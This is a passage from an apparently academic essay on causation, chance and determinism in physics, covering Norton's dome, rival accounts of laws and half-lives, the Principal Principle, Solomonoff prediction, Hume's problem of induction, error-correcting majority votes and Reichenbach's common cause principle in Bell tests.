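The motion seems less odd in reverse. If somebody slides the mass up from the rim at exactly the right speed, it slows down and comes to rest at the top after a finite time. Newton's equations also allow the reverse, in which a mass at rest at the top starts to slide without a push. On a hemisphere, the mass would take forever to reach the top, so a mass at rest there cannot start moving by itself.

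Newton's theory also gives no probabilities for *T*. If every one-second interval were equally likely to contain the start, each would have a probability of zero, because there are infinitely many of them, and the mass would never move. One could instead give the mass a constant chance per second of starting, as with a nucleus, but nothing about the dome, the mass or gravity determines how large that chance should be. For an alpha-emitting nucleus, the barrier and the energy of the alpha particle determine it. The mass on the dome is a more extreme case than radioactive decay, because the theory determines neither when the mass starts moving nor the probability that it starts in a given second.

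### Is the dome Newtonian?

Korolev replies that Newtonian mechanics should require forces to meet the Lipschitz condition, which the force on the dome violates. Under this condition, the forces at two nearby points may differ by at most some fixed multiple *K* of the distance between the points. On the dome, the force at a distance *r* from the top differs from the force at the top by √*r*. This is greater than *Kr* whenever *r* is less than 1/*K*², so no value of *K* is large enough. Where a force meets the condition, Newton's equation has only one solution for each starting position and velocity.

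Norton (2006), in *The Dome*, answers that the condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, so it may exclude too much. He also suspects that his critics object to the dome's idealizations only because they threaten determinism, since textbooks routinely use perfectly rigid surfaces and tables with perfectly sharp edges without objection. Zinkernagel (2010), in *Causal fundamentalism in physics*, argues instead that the motion breaks Newton's first law, and that Norton's version of that law, which concerns only a single instant, is too weak to replace the original.

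In *Norton's Slippery Slope* (2008), Malament thinks that whether Norton's dome shows Newtonian mechanics to be indeterministic depends on what counts as a Newtonian system, which is not entirely clear. He traces the problem to the top of the dome, where the curvature is infinite. A mass moving sideways there, however slowly, flies off the surface.

Nobody could build such a dome, because real surfaces consist of atoms, and quantum theory does not allow a mass to be placed exactly at the top and exactly at rest. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (2025) classes the motion as physically possible, because it is consistent with Newton's law, but not empirically possible, because it depends on idealisations that cannot be relaxed. Norton agrees that the dome tests a theory, not nature. The dome shows that Newton's laws, as textbooks usually state them, do not contain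 a principle of causality. A physicist can exclude the dome by adding the Lipschitz condition, but is then assuming determinism rather than deriving it from those laws.

### Causes as tools and causes in the theory

The philosopher James Woodward asks what causal ideas are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* calls this the functional project, as distinct from the search for what causes ultimately are. Woodward's answer relies on interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer affect it. On his account, a cause is something people could change in this way to change something else or its probability. Moving a radioactive source closer to a detector makes clicks more frequent, and a technician can use that fact whether or not every click has a sufficient cause. So causal ideas can be useful without applying to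 everything.

Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, largely accepts this. He admits that his original dilemma was too simple, because a label that rules nothing out may still have practical value. For example, florists divide plants into flowers and weeds, which helps customers even though botany has no such division. Anselmi, by contrast, argues that a true cause would have to act on nature from outside the laws of physics, and that no such thing exists. But Woodward's technician only has to be outside the apparatus and can still be part of nature.

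Weaver's short book *Causation in Physics* (2025) makes the stronger claim that electromagnetism and quantum mechanics themselves need causation. Weaver's arguments start from the success of experiments. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a material. In X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, physicists use this effect by directing X-rays of a known energy at a sample and measuring the energy of the electrons that come out. They subtract to find how tightly the sample held the electrons, which shows what elements it contains. Weaver allows a cause to give its effect a probability of less than one, so the argument does not require that causes determine which electrons escape.

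Weaver's opponents, whom he calls neo-Russellians, accept that causes matter in medicine and that physicists reason about them in the laboratory, but deny that fundamental physics contains any. They can agree that switching on the X-ray tube causes electrons to come out. They and Weaver disagree about whether the success of such causal reasoning is evidence of causation in the theory itself, or whether the theory's equations, together with facts about large objects such as physicists and tubes, can fully explain it.

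### What gives an atom its half-life

Suppose a lead-212 nucleus decays one second after it forms. Its half-life was still 10.6 hours, though nothing that happened to it in that second shows this. Philosophers have three main explanations of what makes it true that the nucleus had this half-life.

David Lewis developed Hume's view into the best-system account, drawing on John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey. He began with the complete history of the world, past and future, as a collection of particular facts. On this account, the laws are the statements in whichever summary of those facts best balances simplicity and strength. A list of every decay time would leave nothing out but would be far too long, while "Every lead-212 nucleus decays eventually" is short but gives little information. The account allows for chances because a summary may state probabilities, which Lewis judged by fit, meaning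 how probable they make the actual history. If 500 of 1,000 nuclei decay within 10.6 hours, a summary that gives each a 0.5 chance of doing so makes the record about 700 million times more probable than one that gives each a 0.6 chance.

On this account, the short-lived nucleus has its half-life because of what other nuclei do. The best summary of the world's history includes a decay law for lead-212, and this nucleus is lead-212. The account works better than simply equating the chance of decay with the proportion of nuclei that decay, as rare elements show. Physicists have detected only about five atoms of oganesson-294, too few for their lifetimes to settle a half-life. But the best summary would presumably include the general theory of tunnelling, which assigns a half-life to oganesson as it does to polonium.

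David Armstrong and Tim Maudlin think that laws govern events and do not just summarise them. For Armstrong, a law is a relation between properties. In a strict law, having one property necessitates having another. In a law of chance, being a lead-212 nucleus gives a certain probability of decaying within the hour. Maudlin takes laws as basic, without analysing them further. As Weaver summarises his view, laws produce the later states of the world from the earlier ones, either strictly or with probabilities. A nucleus that exists for only a second then has its half-life because the law applied to it during that second. Other nuclei of the same kind are evidence for the law but do not make it true. Lewis objected that Armstrong had not explained how his relation could necessitate anything, and that calling it "necessitation" was not enough.

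The third approach treats chance as a property of the thing itself. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and on this view a nucleus has a tendency of a definite strength to decay, even if it decays at once. Karl Popper introduced the term "propensity" for such tendencies in the 1950s. Laws then describe how things with these tendencies behave.

It is unclear what has the propensity. Stripping a rhenium-187 atom of its electrons shortens its half-life more than a billionfold, so its tendency to decay depends on more than the nucleus. Popper assigned propensities to whole experimental arrangements. In 1985 Paul Humphreys raised another difficulty by pointing out that an earlier event can have a probability given a later one, but tendencies are only towards later events. If a detector beside a strong and a weak source clicks, the probability that the strong source produced the click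 may be 99%, but the click has no tendency to have come from that source. A defender of propensities can answer that only the probabilities of later events given earlier ones are propensities, and that the 99% is a credence calculated from them.

The accounts disagree about whether every nucleus in the history of the world could have decayed exactly when it did if lead-212 had a half-life of 20 hours instead of its actual one. This is possible if laws govern or nuclei have propensities, since the actual record could be an enormous fluke. Lewis's account rules it out, because the record and the rest of history together determine the chances. Followers of Hume object to a difference that could exist without showing up in anything that ever happens. Their opponents think the possibility of such flukes is what it means for something to be a matter of chance.

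### Chances that undermine themselves

Lewis's account gives a nonzero chance to futures that would have made the chances different, a problem he called the "big bad bug". Consider a world that contains only ten nuclei, five of which decay in their first hour, and assume for simplicity that the best summary sets the chance equal to the actual proportion. Each nucleus then has a chance of one half, and the chance that all ten decay in the first hour is 1/1,024. But if all ten did, the proportion would be 1, and so the chance would be 1 instead of one half. Anyone who knows that the chance is one half can therefore be certain that not all ten will decay in the first hour. This contradicts the usual rule that people should match their credence to the chances they know, which requires a credence of 1/1,024 that all ten will.

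In 1994 Lewis adopted a solution that Ned Hall and Michael Thau had suggested. People should match their credence to the chance of an event on the assumption that the theory of chance is itself true. In the small world, this means assuming that exactly five nuclei decay in the first hour. The probability that all ten do is then zero, and the contradiction disappears. The probability for a single nucleus is still one half. For two particular nuclei both to decay, it is

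(5/10) × (4/9) ≈ 0.222

instead of 0.25. In a world with 1,000 nuclei, 500 of which decay in the first hour, the figure would be 0.24975, and with the number of nuclei in the real world nobody could measure the difference. The solution works, but it has a cost. Lewis had thought that the simple matching rule captured everything people know about chance, and on his own account the rule is now only approximately right.

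The problem does not arise if laws govern events or if chances are propensities. On either view, if all ten nuclei decayed within the hour, that would be a coincidence, and each nucleus's chance of decaying in that time would still have been one half.

### Whether a pattern can explain its parts

Armstrong and Maudlin also argue that laws of Lewis's kind cannot explain anything. If the decay law summarises all decays, then a physicist who cites it to explain why half of a sample decayed in 10.6 hours is partly using those decays to explain themselves.

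Barry Loewer replies that "explain" has two meanings here. The decays make the law true, as trees make up a forest. The law explains the decays in the scientific sense, by showing that they belong to a simple pattern that also covers many other events. Marc Lange objects that if the decays help to explain why there is such a law, and the law explains the decays, then the decays still help to explain themselves, even though the two explanations are of different kinds.

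Lewis's defenders deny that if A helps explain B, and B explains C, then A must also help explain C. The motion of one molecule helps make up the temperature of the air in a balloon, and a rise in temperature explains why the balloon swells. But it would be odd to cite that molecule's motion as an explanation of the swelling, since the balloon would have swelled without it. The example weakens Lange's objection, but it leaves the suspicion that a summary is the wrong sort of thing to explain what it summarises.

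If laws govern events, a law explains the steady proportion of decays without circularity. But Armstrong and Maudlin must then either accept the law itself as a fact with no explanation or explain it by a deeper law.

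## Predicting and following rules when some events are chance

Whichever account of laws is right, a physicist who knows the half-life of lead-212 can forecast how much of a sample will decay by tomorrow. The forecast depends on a rule that connects the chances of decay to what the physicist should believe.

### Matching belief to chance

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), named this rule the Principal Principle. If a person is sure that an event has a certain chance of happening, that chance should also be their credence that it will happen. In symbols,

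*C*(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

where *C* is a reasonable person's credence, *A* is the claim that the event happens, *X* is the claim that its chance is *x*, and *E* is the person's other evidence.

The proviso is that *E* must be admissible, meaning that it bears on the event only by bearing on the event's chance. Lewis imagines someone who is sure that a coin is fair but also knows that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. Such a record is normally a reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but if the person remains sure, their credence in heads should still be 50%. A reliable witness's report that the coin landed heads is inadmissible. After hearing it, the person should be nearly certain of heads, although the chance just before the toss was 50%. For a lead-212 nucleus, the admissible evidence includes its age, its full history and the fate of every other nucleus so far, but not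 a click from a detector beside it.

Someone who does not know the chance should average over the possibilities. Suppose a physicist is 80% confident that a nucleus is lead-212, which has a chance of one half of decaying in the next 10.6 hours, and 20% confident that it is lead-214, which is practically certain to decay in that time. The physicist's credence in a decay should be

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.6

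Lewis asked readers four questions about coins and hoped they would find his answers obvious. He did not derive the principle from anything more basic. He had no exact definition of admissibility, but he thought facts about the past are nearly always admissible. An exception would be a prophecy by someone who had foreseen the result. His later amendment of the principle makes no measurable difference for samples of ordinary size.

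Because the principle does not involve causes, a person who knows a nucleus's chance of decaying can plan with a definite credence whether or not anything causes the decay.

### A million decays

Forecasts become much sharper when they concern many nuclei together. Aggarwal, Balaji R and colleagues (2021), in *Generation of 1 GB Full Entropy Random Numbers with the Enhanced-NRBG Method*, describe a chip three millimetres square that contains americium-241. About 4,070 of its nuclei decay every second. Americium-241 has a half-life of more than 400 years, so this rate hardly changes during a measurement, and in four minutes and six seconds the expected number of decays is about a million. If the expected number is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* decays is

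*P*(*k*) = *m*ᵏ exp(−*m*)/*k*!

The number of decays follows a Poisson distribution, whose typical spread is √*m*, where *m* is the expected number. For a million expected decays, the spread is 1,000, or 0.1%. The total will fall within 1,000 of a million about two times in three, and the probability that it differs from a million by more than 1% is less than one in 10²². With only 100 expected decays, the spread would be 10%.

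The same chip is useful because its individual decays are unpredictable. Aggarwal and colleagues compare the gap between two pulses with the next gap, and record a 0 if the first is longer and a 1 otherwise. After further processing, these digits become the starting point for a stream of random numbers.

### Dating with carbon-14

Archaeologists use the decay law in the other direction, to work out how much time has passed. A tree takes in carbon from the air while it lives and stops when it dies. A small part of that carbon is carbon-14, which, as Wilczek notes, has a half-life of about 5,700 years. The age of a piece of wood is

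*t* = 5,700 × log₂(original amount/remaining amount)

If a quarter of the original carbon-14 remains, the ratio is 4, its logarithm to base 2 is 2, and the wood is about 11,400 years old.

Chance contributes very little to the uncertainty in such a date. One gram of carbon from a living tree contains about 60 billion carbon-14 atoms. After two half-lives, the expected number remaining is 15 billion, with a spread of about 106,000, or seven parts in a million. That spread alone would make the date uncertain by about three weeks. Counting adds more uncertainty because a laboratory counts only some of the atoms. If it counts 10,000, the spread is 1%, which makes the age uncertain by about 82 years.

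The largest errors come from not knowing how much carbon-14 the sample started with, rather than from the randomness of decay. The air contained more carbon-14 at the end of the last ice age than it does now, so a laboratory that assumed today's level would date wood from that time more than a thousand years too young. Laboratories correct for this using wood whose age they know from its rings.

### What no forecaster can do

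The loss of predictability is real for a single nucleus, and it can be measured exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a standard score for forecasts called the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the score measures surprise in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual result a probability of one half scores 1 bit, one who gave it a quarter scores 2 bits, and one who was certain of it scores 0.

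Suppose a forecaster gives a probability *q* that a lead-212 nucleus will decay within one half-life. The nucleus has a chance of one half of decaying, so the expected surprise is

−½ log₂ *q* − ½ log₂(1 − *q*) = −½ log₂(*q*(1 − *q*))

The product *q*(1 − *q*) is at most ¼, so the expected surprise is at least 1 bit, and only a forecast of *q* = ½ reaches that minimum. Bolder forecasts have a higher expected surprise. With *q* = 0.9, the surprise is only 0.15 bits if the nucleus decays but 3.32 bits if it survives, which averages 1.74 bits.

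The limit is most severe for forecasts of exactly which nuclei decay. For a thousand nuclei over one half-life, a forecast of the complete list has an expected surprise of at least 1,000 bits, while the minimum for a forecast of how many decay is only about 6 bits. For one lead-212 nucleus over a single second, the minimum is about 0.0003 bits, because the nucleus is so unlikely to decay in that time. Only a forecaster who knew a hidden variable that fixed each decay could beat these limits, and even in Bohm's theory, no one can have that knowledge.

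### Learning a chance from results

These forecasts require the forecaster to know the chances already. People have to learn the chances from results, and several theorems show, each under its own assumptions, that they can do so without knowing a sufficient cause for any single result.

The law of large numbers, which Jacob Bernoulli first proved in a work published in 1713, applies to independent events that all have the same chance *p*. In *n* such events, the probability that the proportion of decays differs from *p* by ε or more is at most

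*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n*ε²)

For a million nuclei with a chance of one half each, the probability of missing by a percentage point or more is therefore at most 1 in 400, and the actual probability is far smaller. For any fixed ε, this upper limit shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Murthy and Usha Devi describe the corresponding practice in quantum physics of preparing many identical copies of a system, measuring each one, and building up the whole distribution from the results.

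The theorem does not guarantee that the observed proportion will approach the chance. Lewis points out that if many tosses each have the same chance of heads, any proportion of heads has some chance of occurring. Similarly, a million nuclei could all decay within one half-life, though the chance is only 1 in 2^1,000,000. Someone who dismisses that possibility because its chance is so small is already using the Principal Principle.

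De Finetti's theorem, to which Koons and Pruss appeal, does not assume that events have chances. It applies to an endless series of results that a person treats as exchangeable, which means that their order makes no difference to how probable the person finds them. A person who watches nuclei one at a time, each for one half-life, might find "decay, survival, survival" exactly as probable as "survival, survival, decay". De Finetti proved that the person's credence in any particular series with *k* decays among *n* nuclei must then have the form

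∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ d*F*(θ)

Here θ, which ranges from 0 to 1, serves as the unknown chance of a decay, and *F* represents the person's opinion about its value.

Exchangeability does not settle what that opinion should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives a family of rules that Rudolf Carnap studied. With two possible results, and *k* decays among *n* nuclei so far, the credence that the next nucleus will decay is

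(*k* + *c*)/(*n* + 2*c*)

where *c* is any positive number. Laplace's rule has *c* = 1. After 90 decays among 100 nuclei, it gives 91/102, or 0.89, whereas a more stubborn person with *c* = 100 arrives at 0.63. After 9,000 decays among 10,000 nuclei the two figures are 0.90 and 0.89. So people with different starting points can come to agree, provided that they all treat the results as exchangeable. That is not always sensible. Hourly counts from a lead-212 sample are not exchangeable, because the sample runs down and high counts tend to come early.

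### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of complexity, proposed a predictor that can learn much more complicated patterns. It takes a weighted average of the forecasts of every computer program that produces probabilities. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and after every result, weight shifts towards the programs that gave it a high probability.

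The guarantee assumes that the true source is a computable probability distribution, meaning that some program can calculate the probability of each next result from the earlier ones. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest such program. That program starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, so the average gives any series of results at least about 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. The predictor's total surprise on any series therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the true chances by at most about *K* bits. If its forecasts kept differing from the true chances by a fixed amount, the expected excess would grow without limit, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

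Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give Solomonoff's 1978 version of the result. Square the difference between the predicted and true probability of each possible result, and add up the squares over all rounds. The expected total is less than

*K* ln 2 + a constant

If a 100-bit program describes the source, the total squared error is at most about 69, ignoring the constant. A forecast that sets the probability of "decay" 0.1 too high also sets the probability of "no decay" 0.1 too low, which adds 0.02 to the total. Even in an endless series, the predictor should therefore make errors that large in at most about 3,500 rounds. After it learns the chances, it still can't predict what each nucleus will do any better than anyone else can.

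A nucleus's chance of decaying might be a number that no program can calculate exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter show that this matters little, because the predictor does almost as well as any computable method, including Laplace's rule. Its total error could keep growing, but only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The main drawback of Solomonoff's predictor is that no computer can run it. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any prediction program, one can construct a series by always choosing a next result to which the program assigns a probability of at most 50%. This procedure is itself a simple program, so the series is computable, yet every result carries at least one bit of surprise for the predictor, however long the series runs. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable series.

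Computer scientists can approximate Solomonoff's predictor, but they lose the full guarantee. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so each language yields a different predictor. Defenders reply that the differences fade in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders cannot both give this reply and recommend approximations, because no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the ideal predictor does.

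Even the ideal guarantee holds only on average over the series a source might produce. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) describes a version of the predictor that fails on one particular series, although the series passes every computable test of randomness for its source. The paper also proposes a different predictor that avoids such failures.

### Chance compared with lawlessness

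Some guarantees comparing a learner with a fixed set of forecasters hold for any sequence of results, even one that follows no law of probability. In each round, every forecaster makes a prediction and receives a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's loss is the average of these losses, weighted by how much it relies on each forecaster. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best forecaster in the set.

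A widely used method for keeping regret small is the Hedge algorithm. It starts with equal weights and, after each round, multiplies each forecaster's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a number that controls how fast the learner reacts. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that with *K* forecasters and *T* rounds the expected regret is at most

(ln *K*)/η + η*T*/2

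A small η makes the first term large, because the learner is slow to abandon bad forecasters. If η is large, the learner overreacts to single results. The best choice of η gives a limit of √(2*T* ln *K*), and *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) states a version half as large, √((*T*/2) ln *K*). According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), such limits hold whenever the losses are bounded, and no algorithm can achieve a slower rate of growth.

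If one forecaster always predicts "decay" and another always predicts "no decay", the learner's regret (its total loss minus the better forecaster's) is at most 59 over 10,000 rounds. If each nucleus has a 90% chance of decaying, the forecaster who always predicts "decay" will be wrong about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of 30. The learner's total loss will therefore probably be below 1,100, and a physicist who knows the chance of decay can predict this in advance.

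The nuclei could be replaced with a device whose light comes on or stays off according to no law, not even a probabilistic one. Exactly one of the two forecasters is right in each round, so the better one is wrong at most 5,000 times and the learner's loss is at most 5,059. This guarantee is no better than tossing a coin. The device may turn out to be easy to predict, for instance if its light happens to come on every time, but nobody has any basis for expecting this. Adding cleverer forecasters helps only if one of them happens to do well.

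Both forecasters would also be wrong about 5,000 times if each nucleus had a one-half chance of decaying. But a physicist could predict that number to within about 50, expect a similar number in the next 10,000 rounds, and work out how much shielding or insurance to buy. For the lawless device, even a perfect record of the past 10,000 rounds gives no probability for the next 10,000. Prediction therefore requires laws of some kind, but not sufficient causes.

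### Hume's problem

People have observed only past results, so they need a reason to think that the laws will continue to hold. David Hume argued that no reasoning can supply one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he assumed that people who infer the future from the past rely on the principle that nature will go on in the same way. They cannot prove this by pure logic, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. They also cannot support it by pointing out that nature has been uniform so far, because anyone who infers future uniformity from past uniformity already assumes the principle. Hume concluded that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit, though he did not suggest that they should stop.

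This argument also applies to the learning theorems, because each guarantee about future chances relies on an assumption that plays the role of Hume's principle. The law of large numbers requires every event, including future ones, to have the same chance. A person who assumes exchangeability treats future results as the same kind of thing as past ones, and the encyclopedia calls exchangeability a natural formal version of Hume's assumption. Sterkenburg regards computability as another such assumption. Regret bounds require no such assumption, which is why they cannot guarantee that a learner will do well.

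The no-free-lunch theorems in computer science are a version of Hume's point. Suppose someone considers every possible series of results equally probable. Among the series that agree with the record so far, half have a decay next. Past results then make no difference to the prediction, and any method of learning will be wrong half the time on average.

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that Solomonoff's predictor can do without Hume's principle. After *n* results *x*, the expected error over the whole future is at most

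(*K*(μ | *x*) + *K*(*n*)) ln 2 + a constant

where *K*(μ | *x*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the true source μ with the help of the past results, and *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that produces the number *n*. Their example is a source that repeats one picture, which takes a million bits to describe. Before the first picture appears, the limit on total error is in the region of a million. After a single picture it is tiny, because the program need only copy what has already appeared. If the future is going to be very different from the past, the limit stays large. The formula therefore covers both cases correctly, but someone who wants to know how large the errors will be still has to know which case is the actual one.

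### Why causes do not solve it

David Armstrong thought the difficulty arises only for someone who regards laws as mere patterns. He argued that people should infer the best explanation of an observed pattern, which is a law that makes things of one kind behave in a certain way. That law entails that unobserved things of that kind behave in the same way. Armstrong thought followers of Hume could not use this argument, because a law that merely summarises the cases cannot explain them.

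Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, grants Armstrong that necessary connections exist and explain regularities. But the evidence consists only of cases observed so far. A necessary connection that has held so far explains that evidence just as well as one that holds for ever, and it implies nothing about tomorrow. Inferring that the connection will always hold requires the kind of inductive inference that Armstrong set out to justify.

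A defender of Armstrong could object that a connection that might end would not be a necessary one. Beebee replies that Armstrong himself considers it contingent that a law connects two particular properties. Movements of the Earth's crust could end Everest's relation of being taller than K2, and she sees no reason why the relation between two properties could not also end. She concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since mountains change and properties do not.

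John Foster has argued instead that a law with an expiry date is more mysterious than a permanent one, and so explains less well. This preference is reasonable, but the argument also has to assume that less mysterious explanations are more likely to be true. Someone who thinks that laws are only patterns can make the same assumption about patterns. Castro (2013), in *On Induction*, defends Armstrong's solution differently, arguing that it works even if the time-limited explanation is equally good. Psillos (2017), in *Induction and Natural Necessities*, rejects all the arguments that natural necessity removes the problem, and *Necessarily the Old Riddle* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, partly on Beebee's grounds.

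Brian Ellis tries to close the gap by arguing that how a thing behaves is part of what it is. On this view, repelling other electrons is part of being an electron, so a particle that didn't repel them couldn't be one. This guarantees how electrons will behave tomorrow, but it doesn't guarantee that the particles in tomorrow's experiment will be electrons. They could be something else that has behaved like electrons until now.

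The same reasoning applies to chance. A physicist may believe that lead-212 nuclei have a real tendency to decay, which gives them a half-life of 10.6 hours. The decays observed so far fit equally well with a tendency that has had this strength until now and will double at midnight. A hidden sufficient cause for every decay wouldn't help, because the physicist would still have to assume that causes of that kind will go on having the same effects. Belief in causes may be justified for other reasons, but it doesn't help answer Hume's problem of induction.

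### Following a rule with unreliable parts

Deduction does not depend on the future resembling the past. The validity of an inference is a relation between its premises and its conclusion, which no event causes or could change.

But a person or computer has to go through physical steps to work out a conclusion, and these can go wrong. In 1979 Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel, the chip maker, explained why single digits stored in computer memories were changing at random without any damage to the chip. The cause was alpha particles from small amounts of uranium and thorium in the chips' packaging. An alpha particle with an energy of 5 million electronvolts can free about 1.4 million electrons as it passes through silicon. Memory cells of that period represented a 0 or a 1 by the presence or absence of a charge of roughly that size, so one particle in the wrong place could change the stored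 digit.

On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when such a particle will emerge. An event without a sufficient cause can therefore make a computer fail to follow a valid rule of inference and draw a false conclusion from true premises.

The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in 1956 how to build reliable machines from parts that fail at random. The simplest method is to carry out each step on three copies and accept the majority's answer. Suppose that each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

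3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 0.01, voting reduces the error rate by a factor of more than 30, to 0.000298. It lowers the error rate whenever *p* is less than one half and raises it when *p* is greater.

The improvement matters most in long calculations. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all go right is about 37%. With three copies and a majority vote at every step, it rises to 99.7%.

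That figure assumes that the vote-counter never fails. If the counter gives the opposite answer with probability ε, the result of each vote is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3*p*² − 2*p*³)

which can never be less than ε when ε is below one half. Von Neumann asked what happens if the results of such votes feed into further votes, and so on indefinitely. Where ε is below one sixth, the error rate can settle at a low value. For ε = 0.01, it stays at about 1.03% however many stages there are. Where ε is above one sixth, the errors gradually swamp the signal, and the output ends up as good as random. To do better than a single counter allows, von Neumann carried each signal on a large bundle of wires and read off what most of them showed.

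A machine that follows a rule needs causes in the sense that its output must depend on its input, so changing the premises would usually change the conclusion. A machine that ignored its input and printed the right answer by luck would not be following the rule. But this dependence can hold with a probability of 0.997 instead of with certainty.

Making the errors independent is harder. Suppose a tenth of the errors in the 1,000-step calculation affect all three copies at once, perhaps because of a power supply fault. The probability of a wrong vote at each step is then at least 0.0001, more than 30 times the value for independent errors. Engineers therefore place copies apart and give them separate power supplies. The deterministic errors of a badly designed circuit can be worse than the random errors caused by a radioactive package, because three copies of the circuit will give the same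 wrong answer every time.

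## Where causal inference breaks down: entangled particles

If three copies of a circuit keep failing at the same moment, an engineer will look for something they share, such as a power supply. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this reasoning as the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to the principle, if two events *A* and *B* happen together more often than they would if they were independent, so that *P*(*A* and *B*) is greater than *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*), and neither causes the other, then they share an earlier cause that accounts for the correlation. Rules of this kind work well even when causes are probabilistic, but they fail for entangled particles.

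### From correlations to causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's own example, a travelling theatre company. The leading man and leading lady are each ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The two usually eat at the same restaurant, where the food is bad one night in ten. Each has an 80% chance of falling ill after bad food and a 10% chance otherwise.

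Reichenbach required a common cause *C* to satisfy

*P*(*A* and *B* | *C*) = *P*(*A* | *C*) *P*(*B* | *C*)

and the same equation must hold when *C* is absent. Bad food passes this test. Both actors fall ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on nights with bad food and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on other nights, which averages 0.073. So the food accounts for the whole correlation. Somebody who already knows whether the food was bad learns nothing more about the lady by hearing that the man is ill. Reichenbach's term for this is that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. The principle applies to the pattern and not to each case. On a night when both actors are ill, there is still a 12% chance that the food was fine.

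Causal models extend the idea to many variables. A researcher draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, without any loops, and assigns each variable a probability for every combination of its direct causes, called its parents. The probability of a complete set of values is then a product:

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

This formula implies the Markov condition: given its parents, a variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. If the leading man's illness causes an understudy to appear, anyone who knows whether the man is ill can ignore the food and the lady's health when predicting whether the understudy will appear.

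To work backwards from data to arrows, researchers also need to assume faithfulness, which means that independence in the data results from missing arrows and not from influences that happen to cancel. Suppose the two actors' illnesses in a company are independent. Neither illness may affect the other, or the man's colds may infect the lady, raising her chance of illness by five percentage points, while his coughing makes her avoid everybody else, lowering it by five points. Faithfulness rules out the second explanation, which requires the two effects to match exactly. If the infection added six points instead of five, the illnesses would be correlated. With no arrow between them, their independence doesn't depend on such a match.

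### Why chance alone is harmless

None of this requires sufficient causes. Bad food makes illness likely without guaranteeing it, and it would screen off one illness from the other just as well if who fell ill were a matter of pure chance.

A single chance event with two linked results is more awkward. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a two-kilogram brick falls and breaks into pieces of 1.2 and 0.8 kilograms. If chance determines where it cracks, the weights of the pieces are correlated, but nothing before the break screens one off from the other. *The common cause principle* (Arntzenius 1993) discusses a particle that splits by chance into two parts whose momenta must balance. Nancy Cartwright imagines a factory that makes a chemical with probability 0.8 and always releases a pollutant along with it. The two occur together with probability 0.8, whereas screening off would require 0.64.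 Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists.

The broken brick does not necessarily refute the common cause principle. The crack forms before anyone weighs the pieces, and once its position is known, the weight of one piece gives no further information about the weight of the other. The principle therefore survives if an undetermined event, such as the brick cracking where it does, can be a common cause.

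A chance event at the source that gave each particle its own properties cannot explain the correlations between entangled particles, because Bell's theorem rules out explanations based on such shared instructions. The pair's quantum state cannot be the common cause either, at least in Reichenbach's sense, because it is the same in every round of the experiment, and holding it fixed leaves the correlation in place. The common cause principle could still hold in a world with chance but no entanglement, so the problem entanglement creates for causal inference is separate from the lack of a sufficient cause for each result.

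### An influence that never shows up

Wood and Spekkens (2014), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, applied the method to Bell tests. Write *X* and *Y* for the settings at the two stations, and *A* and *B* for the results. Apart from accidents of particular quantum states, the data contain just three basic independences:

- The settings *X* and *Y* are independent of each other.
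- Given *X*, the result *A* is independent of the distant setting *Y*.
- Given *Y*, the result *B* is independent of the distant setting *X*.

Because of the last two, nobody can send a signal by choosing a setting.

The best-known computer programs for finding causes use only lists of independences like this one. Here they produce the diagram that Bell assumed, with an arrow from each setting to the nearby result and a hidden common cause λ of both results. That diagram cannot give a CHSH value *S* above 2. The programs produce the same diagram for pairs that physicists measure only upright or sideways, where shared instructions do reproduce the data. The two experiments have the same independences but differ in the strength of their correlations, which the programs ignore.

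Wood and Spekkens then looked for any other diagram that would work, and eliminated them all:

1. The three independences together imply that *X* is independent of *B*, and *Y* of *A*, even with nothing else given. By faithfulness, there can be no arrow and no hidden common cause between *X* and *Y*, between *X* and *B*, or between *Y* and *A*.
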